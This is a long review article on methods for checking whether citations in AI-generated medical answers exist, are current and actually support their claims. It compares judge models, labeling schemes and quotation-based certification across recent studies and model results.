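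The prompt may also have raised the rates by asking for ten papers. A model that could produce only four suitable real papers had to invent six or list fewer than ten. A clinical answer rarely needs ten papers on one point, so these rates are not a good estimate of how often an ordinary answer contains an invented reference.

An invented PMID usually belongs to a real paper, whereas an invented title almost never does. Much the same failure therefore appears as a real paper from the wrong field in one study and as a non-existent source in the other. The gap between the 28.3% and the 6% to 8% of non-existent PMIDs is thus not evidence that models recall numbers better than titles.

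Seifi and Seyfi also found that, of the 85 invented references, 54% had no identifier, 42% had one that was broken or led to a different paper, and three (3.5%) had one that resolved correctly. A check that tests only whether the identifier resolves could therefore pass more than those three, which is a good reason to compare the title as well.

### Retracted and outdated sources

A retracted paper still has a PMID and usually a working link, so it passes every check described so far. The audit by Ahmed and colleagues had no separate category for retracted papers, and a retracted paper with the right keyword would have counted as relevant.

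In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar describes a 2025 study by Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and his team. They gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, and asked it to rate the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, and most of the articles got high ratings. When the team asked whether claims from retracted articles were true, ChatGPT gave a broadly favorable answer almost two-thirds of the time and called the claim false 1% of the time.

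ChatGPT did not have to find or cite sources in the study, so the results don't show how often retracted papers turn up in clinical answers. They do suggest that evaluators should not rely on a model to notice a retraction. Software can also check for retractions, because PubMed labels retracted publications and Crossref distributes a large database of them. A person may still have to read the retraction notice, since a journal can retract a paper for plagiarism even if its findings are sound. An answer may also cite a retracted paper to warn readers about it.

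It is harder to check whether a guideline is out of date. Software can read the publication date, but the date alone doesn't show whether a newer edition has replaced the guideline. In a sample configuration for Ahmed and colleagues' system, the PubMed search covers only 2015 to 2025. That range would exclude a sound trial from 2010 but allow a 2016 guideline that has since been replaced. An evaluator who works with a fixed set of guidelines can keep a list of current editions and compare each citation with it. For a chatbot that searches the open web, someone would have to maintain such a list for every organization it might cite.

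### Patients, study design and website reputation

PubMed records often include subject headings for patients' age group and sex, and labels for study type, such as randomized trial or case report. Software can use these to flag an answer about an adult that cites a study of children, or a treatment recommendation that relies on a single case. The headings are too coarse for many clinical distinctions. For example, they would not show DAPA-HF's limit on ejection fraction, so someone would have to read the abstract or the full paper to find it.

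Another approach is to rate the website. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested four assistants with web search on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 of them on health. They rated the cited sites using a media credibility database and counted government and research sites as credible. On the health claims, an average of 77% of GPT-5's rated sources were credible, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, 90% for Qwen Chat and 92% for Perplexity. At most 1.3% of any assistant's sources had low credibility, and the rest had ratings in between. GPT-5 scored 95% in its "thinking" mode and 75% without it.

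Ratings like these can help identify answers that rely on a disinformation site or a social media post. They are much less useful for distinguishing between medical papers, because a strong trial and a retracted one can appear on the same reputable site.

### Evidence tiers and GRADE

Some systems attach a quality label to each citation. Ahmed and colleagues' system stores medical facts in a knowledge graph, a database of statements that link one thing to another, such as a disease to its treatment. It gives each statement one of three tiers:

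- **Gold:** the statement comes from a curated source, such as a clinical guideline, or matches a statement from one.
- **Silver:** at least two language models extracted the same statement, or at least two publications support it.
- **Bronze:** one model extracted the statement from one publication.

The system relabels gold, silver and bronze as "high", "moderate" and "low" on the cards that show these citations to readers. Those terms come from GRADE, a method that guideline groups use to rate how certain they are about a body of evidence.

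A GRADE rating takes more judgment than this. Reviewers gather all the studies that bear on one outcome, such as hospital admissions. Evidence from randomized trials usually starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies at low. The reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: a risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished results, or indirectness, meaning that the patients or treatments differ from those in question. They can also raise it, such as when the effect is very large. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

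A single paper has no fixed GRADE rating. DAPA-HF might contribute to high-certainty evidence for patients with an ejection fraction of 35%, but reviewers could lower the rating for indirectness if the question were about a man whose ejection fraction was 45%.

The tiers instead measure how well the software has confirmed that a statement appears in its sources. If two models extract the same statement from a report on ten patients, it is rated silver and the reader sees "moderate". If only one model extracts a finding from a large, well-run trial, and no other source repeats it, the finding is rated bronze and the reader sees "low". According to the paper's supplement, the tiers reflect confidence in how the software built the graph, which makes the GRADE labels misleading. The labels could also influence treatment, because the model has instructions to list treatments with gold-tier support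 first. The eye-muscle paper that the system cited for Guillain-Barré syndrome carried a gold label.

Language models do not yet look like a good alternative for assigning the grade. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested models on more than 8,000 questions drawn from systematic reviews. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the questions correctly but classified the quality of the evidence correctly for only 38.8%. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which a language model wrote from the reviews' abstracts. Human reviewers noticed that this model sometimes overlooked statements that the evidence was weak.

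Wang and Chen also compared a model's scores with the evidence levels in American Heart Association guidelines. The scores averaged about 4.1 to 4.2 for the strongest level and 3.6 to 3.8 for the weakest. The order was right, but the gap is probably too small to grade individual recommendations reliably. If a guideline or systematic review already gives a grade, it is safer to copy that grade, along with the edition and the exact question it applies to.

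## Judging whether the source supports the claim

A real, up-to-date paper on the right disease can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. An evaluation can involve thousands of claims and sources, so researchers usually use an automated judge to compare each claim with its cited source, then check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge needs at least a claim and some text from the source. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), a February study from the US National Library of Medicine, gave the judge one sentence from an answer and the title and abstract of the cited paper. The prompt instructed the judge to "solely verify whether the reference can support the claim" and to reply "attributable" or "not attributable". The word "solely" is useful because a model with some medical knowledge might otherwise approve a claim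 just because it is true.

Some evaluators, including Zhang and colleagues, also supply the user's question. Some ask for more than a label, such as a probability or an explanation.

Judge models' explanations help reviewers but can be wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) tested judge models on claims about cancer mutations from CIViC, a public database. Experts found major errors in 14% of the GPT-4.1 explanations they read. In one, the model wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen when it had not.

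### Label schemes

Evaluators use several sets of labels:

- **Two labels:** the source supports the claim or it does not.
- **Three labels:** the source entails the claim, contradicts it or is neutral.
- **Four labels:** Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, separate papers that are on topic but cannot settle the claim ("neutral") from papers on something else ("not relevant"). Their dataset is called MedAESQA.
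- **Five-point scale:** Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, use −2 for strong contradiction, −1 for partial contradiction, 0 for neutral or unrelated, +1 for partial agreement and +2 for strong agreement.

One answer in MedAESQA claims that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They are trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy, prolonged exposure therapy, stress management, and EMDR, in which patients recall the trauma while making guided eye movements. The cited paper covers cognitive behavioral therapy and EMDR but does not mention the other two. The table gives the likely label for this citation under each scheme, and for two invented citations:

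| Scheme | Real paper, covers two of the four treatments | Invented trial in which stress management failed | Invented paper on knee surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | Not supported (strict) or supported (lenient) | Not supported | Not supported |
| Three labels | Neutral | Contradicts | Neutral |
| Four labels | Neutral | Contradicts | Not relevant |
| Five-point scale | +1 | −1 or −2 | 0 |

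Researchers often convert one labeling scheme into another, which can change the verdict. Clinicians labeled the real PTSD citation neutral. For the two-label test in BioACE, Gupta and colleagues turned every label except "supports" into "not attributable", so this citation fails. Jin and colleagues trained a model that gave the same citation +1, which they count as support, so it passes under their scheme.

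A score of +1 can also mean two different things. Jin and colleagues define it as indirect or tentative support, which describes the strength of the evidence, but the PTSD paper scored +1 because it covered only half of the claim. A small pilot study of all four treatments might get the same score, although a doctor would read the two citations differently.

Their prompt also sets a score of 0 for papers on different patients, treatments or measurements. A claim about all SGLT2 inhibitors that cites a trial of dapagliflozin could score 0 under that rule or +1 under the definition of partial agreement.

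Partial support is easy to leave undefined. In one part of BioACE, the judge compares a list of facts from the answer with a list of facts from the abstract. According to the method description, one supported fact is enough for the label "supports", but the prompt requires support for every fact.

### How clinicians labeled MedAESQA

MedAESQA contains 40 health questions that members of the public sent to the National Library of Medicine. Each question has 30 machine-written answers, which research teams produced for a 2024 evaluation exercise. The teams could attach up to three PubMed IDs to each sentence, and the answers contain 8,111 citations.

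Clinicians compared each sentence with the title and abstract of the cited paper, chose one of the four labels and marked the passage that justified their choice. To count as support, an abstract needed at least one sentence that agreed with the claim and none that contradicted it. At least three clinicians judged each citation, and the majority label counted. By this standard, 5,489 citations (68%) supported the sentence they were attached to.

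On average, 82% of the clinicians chose the winning label when it was "supports", 68% when it was "contradicts" and 60% when it was "neutral". A two-to-one vote gives 67%, so they were often divided over neutral citations. A judge that disagrees with one of these labels is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Entailment classifiers and prompted models

An entailment classifier is usually a small language model that reads the claim and the source together and outputs a probability for each label instead of generating text. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, DeBERTa, on about 1,000 pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and abstracts with expert labels. It labeled 89% of 122 held-out pairs correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-4 and 80% for GPT-4o.

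That lead is about ten pairs, and both GPT models are now old. The classifier also did much worse on HealthVer, a set of claims about COVID-19. Its accuracy there was 50%, or 52% after training on slightly more SciFact data. Even the better version recognized only 29% of the supporting pairs and labeled far too many pairs "no evidence". A classifier can evidently do well on one dataset and poorly on another that looks similar, so evaluators should test it on the kind of answer they plan to score.

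A prompted large model needs no training examples, and an evaluator can change its labels by rewriting the instructions, but it may apply a different standard of support from the evaluator's. In the study by Reisle and colleagues, GPT-4.1 labeled 74% of the cancer claims correctly and Gemini 2.5 labeled 72%. A much smaller Llama model with additional training reached 89%, and small classifiers reached 86%.

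The comparison probably favors the trained models. Software had altered or generated more than half of the test claims to imitate mistakes by the database's contributors, for example by replacing a disease with a broader or narrower term. The trained models had learned from thousands of similar examples, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini had been given none. Training helped less with the explanations. Experts rated 84% of GPT-4.1's explanations as helpful, with at most minor problems, but only 39% to 45% of the Llama models' explanations.

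### The comparison in BioACE

Gupta and colleagues compared nine judges on the MedAESQA citations. They first used each one as it came, then either trained it further on answers to 20 other questions or adjusted the score above which it accepted a citation. The table shows F1 for six of the judges with the two-label scheme and the whole abstract:

| Judge | Type | F1 as it came | F1 after training or adjustment |
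|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | Prompted large model | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| AttrScore (FLAN-T5 version) | Model trained for attribution | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| FLAN-UL2 | Prompted model | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| T5-XXL-TRUE | Entailment model | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| AlignScore | Consistency score | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | Consistency score | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Llama-3.3 matched the human labels best, but only slightly better than the next few models. The lower-ranked judges were mostly too strict. T5-XXL-TRUE, for example, had the highest precision of the nine but missed over 40% of the citations that clinicians considered supportive.

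Since 68% of the citations are supportive, a judge that approved every citation would have a precision of 68% and a recall of 100%. If the F1 in the table refers to the "attributable" label alone, that judge would score 81, higher than all nine judges in the table. Gupta and colleagues noticed the related problem that the best cutoff for the score-based judges tended to be as low as possible. Reports on a judge should therefore state how often it catches unsupported citations, as well as its F1.

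The researchers also tested whether the judges could rank the 30 answering systems in the same order as the clinicians. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.96 or higher when systems were ranked by the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation. When they were ranked by the share of citations that support their sentence, the correlation was only 0.38 when the judge read the abstract and 0.58 when it compared lists of facts. Systems are probably easier to rank on the first measure because they differed greatly in how often they cited anything, and two never did.

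### Training a small judge

Large models are expensive to run on millions of citations. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues, also at the National Library of Medicine, introduced Med-V1, a pair of judges with only three billion parameters each. Experts could not label enough examples to train them, so the researchers had other models do it:

1. GPT-4o-mini read a million PubMed abstracts and wrote two claims for each, one that the abstract should support and one that it should refute.
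2. A search tool found the ten PubMed articles closest to each claim, which gave about 20 million pairs.
3. GPT-4o-mini scored each pair from −2 to +2 and explained its reasoning.
4. For claims whose articles received a mixture of scores, two stronger models scored the pairs as well. The researchers kept a pair if two of the three models gave the same score and the third was within one point.

This left 1.5 million pairs. Because the search often found articles other than the one the claim came from, many pairs are near misses like those in real citations. The last step dropped pairs on which the models disagreed widely, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

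Med-V1 first learned to reproduce the scores and explanations. It then practiced on the same pairs and received a reward for each answer:

reward = 0.5 × (2 − |predicted score − correct score|)

An exact match earns 1, an error of one point earns 0.5, and mistaking strong agreement for strong contradiction earns −1. A judge therefore loses less for confusing partial with full support than for missing a contradiction.

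Jin and colleagues tested the two judges on 14,274 pairs from five biomedical datasets, after merging partial and strong verdicts to leave three labels. The judges averaged 72.8% and 73.2% accuracy, up from about 51% before training. Larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. On the MedAESQA citations, the two judges scored 74.8% and 73.3%, and GPT-5 scored 70.3%. Answering "supports" every time would be right for about 68% of the original MedAESQA citations.

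Two reviewers examined 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors and concluded that in 139 of them, the claim was badly written or Med-V1's verdict was also acceptable. The PTSD citation was one of the 139. Much of the remaining gap may therefore lie in the test labels. A better judge would not necessarily get a better score, so these models' similar scores do not mean that they have all reached the limit of the task.

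### Seven citation formats

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to check GPT-4o's and GPT-5's answers to 40 MedAESQA questions. They asked the models for citations in seven formats: five standard reference styles (NLM, AMA, Vancouver, APA and MLA), PMIDs alone and DOIs alone. Software matched each citation to a PubMed article, and Med-V1 compared the claim with that article's title and abstract. They counted Med-V1 scores of +1 and +2 as support.

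| Format | Citations matched to a PubMed article | Matched but unsupported, GPT-4o | Matched but unsupported, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reference styles | 45% to 83% | 43% to 56% | 45% to 53% |
| PMID alone | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| DOI alone | A minority | Over 80% | 48% |

PMIDs were the most likely to exist but the least likely to lead to a source that supported the claim, because a made-up PMID usually belongs to some real paper. Among the reference styles, NLM, AMA and Vancouver citations matched more often (61% to 83%) than APA and MLA citations (45% to 50%). Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-5's better result with DOIs to better memorization.

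GPT-5 also made far more claims per answer, 19 to 36 depending on the format, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o. It made more supported claims (2.6 to 8.3, compared with 0.2 to 3.2), but also many more unsupported ones. Human experts made about 10 claims per answer.

The differences between formats are more reliable than the individual rates. Jin and colleagues treated every unmatched citation as invented, but some may have been real sources that PubMed does not list. The matching software took the top search result, which could be the wrong paper. Med-V1 misjudges about a quarter of MedAESQA citations, and it was given only abstracts.

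### Abstracts and full papers

An abstract leaves out most of what a paper reports. Reisle and colleagues found that 61% of the clinically relevant claims in CIViC depend on results or tables that are not in the abstract. A judge given only the abstract cannot confirm such claims, even if the citation is correct.

This problem affects how to read Ahmed and colleagues' audit of the system they built. They drew 200 pairs of claims and PMIDs from its answers, with at most five pairs per paper, and had GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers, compare each claim with the cited paper's abstract.

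| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entails | 106 | 53% |
| Neutral | 92 | 46% |
| Contradicts | 2 | 1% |

The paper's abstract reports this result as "99% claim-support agreement". That figure counts both neutral and entailed pairs, so it is the share of claims that the source's abstract did not contradict. Ahmed and colleagues also compare the 1% contradiction rate with published rates of 18% to 50% for invented citations and unsupported claims. A fairer comparison would use the 47% of claims that the source's abstract did not entail.

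The neutral label covered both relevant and irrelevant papers. The researchers had told GPT-4.1 to use it whenever the abstract did not mention the claim, because abstracts of reviews and guidelines often describe only how the paper is organized. But there was no label for irrelevant papers, so GPT-4.1 labeled those neutral too.

Both kinds appear among the seven gold-tier pairs, none of which GPT-4.1 marked as entailed. Five cite a guideline on Duchenne muscular dystrophy whose abstract lists the topics it covers, and the full text may well support the claims. The other two cite the paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles that a neurologist had already flagged as off target. GPT-4.1 marked 67% of the bronze-tier pairs as entailed, probably because more of them cite primary studies, whose abstracts give specific results.

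A paper on an unrelated subject almost never contradicts a claim. Most of the PMIDs that Claude Opus 4.6 cited from memory belonged to papers in other fields. Under the same rules, nearly all of those citations would count as neutral, and the model could also have scored close to 99%.

If GPT-4.1's labels are right, the full papers support between 53% and 99% of the claims. Reading the papers behind the 92 neutral pairs, or a random sample of them, would narrow this range. Adding a "not relevant" label would also help and take little extra work.

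Citations by human experts can look just as weak when a judge sees only abstracts. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations from published clinical guidelines. It found full or partial support in the abstract for 54% and flagged about 5% as contradictions. Two reviewers checked 100 of the flagged contradictions and confirmed 32. The others included badly worded claims, errors by Med-V1 and abstracts with too little detail. So a low support rate from abstracts does not by itself show that a system cites badly, and a person should check any flagged contradiction before acting on it.

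Full papers pose a different problem because language models can overlook details in long texts. Reisle and colleagues split each paper into passages of 1,000 characters, ranked them by relevance to the claim and gave the judge the top five. In a manual check, the five passages were adequate in 70 of 75 cases. The trained Llama model was up to 85% accurate with these passages, compared with 89% with evidence prepared in advance. The method leaves out figures and supplementary files, which some claims depend on.

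### Numbers and negation

One of the two contradictions in the audit by Ahmed and colleagues was a claim that about 6% of patients with myasthenia gravis have a particular antibody, when the cited abstract gave 4.2%. The citation is poor, but "contradicts" may be too strong for an approximate figure that varies between groups of patients. Evaluators need a rule for how far a claimed number can differ from the one in the source, and it should be stricter for a dose than for a prevalence.

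Judges can also make errors when the numbers are correct. Košprdić and colleagues found that their classifier missed some supported claims when the abstract contained many numbers or used abbreviations. It labeled others as contradictions when the claim and the abstract described different time frames.

Contradictions are hard to detect when the source contains no word like "not". One test set included the claim that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a diabetes drug, are cardiovascular. The source abstract contradicted this by reporting that the most common ones were gastrointestinal, but a classifier answered "no evidence". Of the 27 contradictions in the test, it missed six and labeled four of those as support. Evaluators should watch in particular for contradictions labeled as support, since they make a wrong claim look well sourced.

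Null results need similar care. According to one guideline that Jin and colleagues checked, patients who exercised before a knee replacement had better physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited pilot trial found no significant effect on that measure and no lasting benefit. Med-V1 gave the citation −2, which seems right because the guideline attributed an improvement to this trial. But a small trial without a significant result would be only weak evidence against a general claim that such exercise helps.

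### Populations and medical inference

In the second contradiction in the 200-pair audit, the cited review covered the wrong disease. The claim that weakness peaks within two to four weeks is true of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the review was about CIDP, a related condition in which symptoms develop over eight weeks or more. GPT-4.1 detected the error because the time frames conflict. If the review had not mentioned timing, the wrong citation would have counted as neutral.

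Smaller mismatches are more common. Reisle and colleagues used their judge to find 66 CIViC entries that needed correction, and 29 of them had the wrong level of detail, such as "breast cancer" where the paper described a patient with breast ductal carcinoma. An entry that is broader than its source can overstate the evidence. A finding in one subtype shows that some patients with breast cancer respond to a drug, but not that patients with breast cancer respond in general.

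Many claims also need a step of reasoning that the source does not spell out. In that study, 88% of the experts' disagreements about labels were between "not enough information" and one of the other two labels. Some of these were about whether a detail could be inferred from the passage or had to be stated in it.

Suppose a trial reports that a drug lowered HbA1c, a blood test of average blood sugar over about three months. To accept the claim that the drug lowers blood sugar, a judge has to know what the test measures, as any clinician would. The claim that the drug prevents heart attacks would need a result the trial does not report. A workable rule might let the judge use definitions, standard abbreviations and arithmetic, but not findings from other studies.

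Models do not reliably stay within such limits. Med-V1 accepted a claim that febrile seizures (seizures caused by fever in young children) increase the risk of developing epilepsy, even though it wrote in its explanation that the source did not directly confirm this. Gemini 2.5, however, correctly inferred that a claim was right despite a misprint in the cited paper. The claim named the mutation S80N, but the paper had S80I in one place. The model used the DNA code given in the paper to identify S80I as the error.

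## Requiring a quotation that proves the claim

Even when a cited paper supports a claim, a doctor checking the claim still has to find the right passage. In a stricter design, the model attaches a word-for-word quotation to every claim, and the quotation alone should be enough to establish the claim.

Clinicians seem to like seeing the source passage. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) showed 46 clinicians and trainees machine-written summaries of invented patient records. Clicking on a sentence opened the original note and highlighted the closest matching passage. Participants said that citations to whole documents left them searching for the passage, and they rated the tool's usability 86 out of 100 on average. The study measured opinions and did not test whether people caught more errors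 or worked faster. One author also works for a company in the field.

### The Johns Hopkins test

In their September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested whether current models can supply such quotations. Their sources were three American Heart Association guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention (2019), high blood pressure (2025) and cholesterol (2026), and the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections. One question in each set asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one was about how to discuss the options with a patient.

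Deepseek-v4-flash chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models answered from those sections so that differences in search ability would not affect the comparison. In three trial runs, it chose about four sections per question and included the section the question was based on 92% of the time. A vector search that returned five sections included it 80% of the time, and a keyword search 73%.

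These conditions are favorable because every question has an answer somewhere in the guidelines, and the search usually finds it. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions from the same prompts and objected only to the wording of five, so the questions are at least reasonable. But working doctors may ask vaguer questions, or questions the guidelines do not cover, and the models would probably do worse on those.

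The models had instructions to answer in two or three short sentences and to keep each quotation short.

### From claim to certified claim

The evaluation passes each sentence through four stages:

1. **Claim:** the sentence makes a checkable clinical statement.
2. **Citation present:** a citation covers the claim, which in the main results means that it directly follows it.
3. **Quotation verbatim:** the quoted words appear in the guideline section that the citation names.
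4. **Quotation sufficient:** the verbatim quotations attached to the claim support every part of it.

The **certified claim rate** is the share of claims that reach the end:

certified claim rate = claims fully supported by their verbatim quotations / all claims

Software handles the third stage. It accepts a quotation that matches the section exactly or differs only in formatting, such as capital letters, spacing, the style of dashes or the guideline's own reference numbers. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appear in the section in the same order. At least two pieces must be ten characters or longer, and shorter pieces don't count.

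The ellipsis rule can let through a quotation that misrepresents its source. Suppose a guideline reads "Aspirin is recommended after a heart attack. It is not recommended for adults over 70 without heart disease." The quotation "Aspirin is recommended … for adults over 70" would pass, although it reverses the advice. Few models used ellipses, and gpt-4.1-mini had the highest share of quotations that passed this way, at 7%.

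Tables and figures are another weak point, because Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe them from the guidelines into text, and the software compares quotations with that text. If GPT-4o misread a dose, a quotation could match the transcription and still differ from the printed guideline.

In the fourth stage, deepseek-v4-flash acts as the judge. It receives the question, the claim and the verbatim quotations, but may not treat the question as evidence. It rates each claim three times as fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted, and the majority verdict counts.

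### Results for the fourteen models

The table shows the percentage of claims left after each stage for seven of the models. The last two columns use lenient and strict standards of support.

| Model | Claims | Citation present | Quotation verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported (certified claim rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
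| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Most models can copy text accurately. All 1,065 of claude-opus-5's quotations passed the check, and 99.5% of them matched character for character. The exceptions were three small models: claude-haiku-4.5, gpt-4.1-mini and glm-4.7-flash. Between 21% and 34% of their quotations were not verbatim, and they also left many claims without a citation.

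For the stronger models, nearly all the losses come at the last stage. Claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4 score almost the same under lenient support, at 97.7% and 98.3%, but differ by more than 38 points under strict support. Lenient support is therefore a poor predictor of whether a reader can rely on the quotation alone. Model size isn't a reliable predictor either, since the small gpt-5-mini ranked first and claude-opus-5 ranked in the lower half.

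The choice of denominator also affects how the models compare here. Among claims that had a verbatim quotation, 44% of claude-haiku-4.5's were fully supported, compared with 38% of claude-opus-5's. Claude-haiku-4.5 has a lower certified claim rate because so many of its claims had no verbatim quotation.

These figures come from a single run. In two repeats, claude-opus-5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and gpt-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

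The same model, deepseek-v4-flash, selected the guideline sections, filtered the claims and judged support, which could have biased the results because it was also one of the fourteen models under test. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of cases by hand and mostly agreed with its judgments. The team also tried two other judges. With gpt-5-mini as judge, the share of quoted claims with full support barely changed for gpt-5.4 (76%) or claude-opus-5 (39%). With the stricter grok-4.3, it fell to 64% and 30%, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The score for deepseek-v4-flash's own answers fell by 5 points under gpt-5-mini and 14 under grok-4.3, but the two Gemini models lost slightly more, so there is no clear sign that it favored itself. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that its filtering of the claims affected the results.

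### Four ways a quotation falls short

Across the fourteen models, 3,145 claims had a verbatim quotation that neither fully supported nor contradicted them. Only two claims contradicted their quotations. The judge sorted the shortfalls into four types:

- **Unsupported addition (87%):** the claim contains something that the quotation does not mention, such as a dose or a reason.
- **Inflated strength (9%):** the quotation has a treatment that "may be considered", and the claim has one that the patient "should" take.
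- **Inflated scope (4%):** the quotation covers people with diabetes, and the claim covers everyone.
- **Association turned into cause (under 1%):** the quotation reports that two things occur together, and the claim has one causing the other.

If a claim both added a detail and overstated a point, the judge recorded the overstatement, so the high share of additions does not come from this rule. Additions are arguably the least worrying type, because the added detail may be correct and appear elsewhere in the guideline, whereas an overstatement changes the advice.

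One of claude-opus-5's answers shows how an addition arises. It advised counseling a patient about aspirin to prevent preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure:

| Part of the claim | Present in the quotation |
|---|---|
| Counsel her about low-dose aspirin | Yes |
| The dose is 81 mg a day | Yes |
| She should start from 12 weeks of pregnancy | No |
| The purpose is to reduce her risk of preeclampsia | Yes |

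The claim passes under lenient support but fails under strict support, because a doctor could not confirm the timing from the quotation. The advice is still clinically reasonable. *Aspirin Use to Prevent Preeclampsia and Related Morbidity and Mortality* (2021), from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that issues advice on preventive care, recommends 81 mg of aspirin a day after 12 weeks of pregnancy for people at high risk of preeclampsia.

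The quotation also begins partway through a sentence, at "should be counseled", so it leaves out whom the advice is for. The pocket version of the blood pressure guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* has the whole recommendation, which is for people with hypertension who are planning a pregnancy or become pregnant. The recommendation does not give a starting week, so even with the full sentence, the model would still have needed a second passage for the timing.

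Cutting the population out of a quotation can hide a more serious error. The judge records inflated scope only if the quotation states the narrower group. If a model dropped the words about hypertension and then gave the same advice to a woman with normal blood pressure, the judge could not tell that the guideline's recommendation was narrower. Requiring quotations to be whole sentences would prevent some of these cases.

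### Claim length, missing evidence and the prompt

Strict scoring penalizes long claims, and more than half of claude-opus-5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. But claude-opus-5 also did worse on claims of similar length:

| Length of claim | gpt-5.4, fully supported | claude-opus-5, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 81% | 59% |
| 25 to 34 words | 76% | 43% |
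| 35 words or more | 72% | 28% |

If claude-opus-5 had written claims with the same mix of lengths as gpt-5.4 and kept its success rate in each row, its overall rate would have been about 45% instead of 38%. By this measure, length explains roughly a sixth of the 39-point gap between the two models, or somewhat more if their claims also differ in length within each row.

Both claude-opus-5 and gemini-3.8-flash supplied about 1.2 characters of quotation for each character of claim, yet gemini-3.8-flash had full support almost twice as often, so the amount of quoted text does not explain the rest of the difference. Gemini-3.8-flash seems to have quoted passages that matched its claims better, or kept its claims closer to the passages.

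Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had already read. For each partly supported claim with an unsupported addition, Zhang and colleagues had deepseek-v4-flash search those sections for passages that supported the whole claim, then used software to check that the passages were verbatim. The search succeeded for 316 of claude-opus-5's 345 such claims. Adding these to the 244 claims that already had full support raised the model's rate of full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The same search raised gpt-5.4's rate to 92.7%, but claude-haiku-4.5's to only 38.6%, because most of its claims had failed at earlier stages.

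The 85.1% figure is probably a little high, since deepseek-v4-flash both found the passages and decided they were enough, without a second judge. Still, it suggests that claude-opus-5 mostly stayed within the guidelines and quoted too little of the relevant text. Of the 98 claims that still lacked full support, 54 overstated what they quoted, and a longer quotation would probably not fix those.

Some quotations did not fully support their claims, partly because the instructions asked for a "short" quotation. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supports every point in the claim, full support among quoted claims rose by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotations became 27% longer. The certified claim rate rose from 78.3% to 88.6% for gpt-5-mini and from 37.1% to 54.0% for claude-opus-5. Some of claude-opus-5's gain may be due to chance, because it scored about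 43% in both repeats with the original prompt. For gpt-4.1-mini the rate fell from 13.2% to 8.3%, as the model cited sources for fewer claims and copied quotations less accurately. A developer should therefore test a stricter prompt on the model that will use it.

### Whether demanding a quotation changes the answer

Requiring a model to find a quotation might make its answers more or less accurate. Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simpler task in *Show Your Work*. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial accepted patients with localized cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". One version of the task asked for a label alone, and the other asked for a label and an exact quotation from the abstract. The models repeated each version three times.

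| Model | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy with quotation | Usable answers, label only | Usable answers with quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.5% | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 91.0% | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 72.5% | 96.0% | 94.5% |

All three models gave slightly fewer usable answers (those in the right format that commit to a label) when they had to quote, mostly because they answered "unclear" more often. Only Claude Opus 4.5's drop in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The requirement evidently did not make the models more accurate overall, and it may have interfered with one model's labeling.

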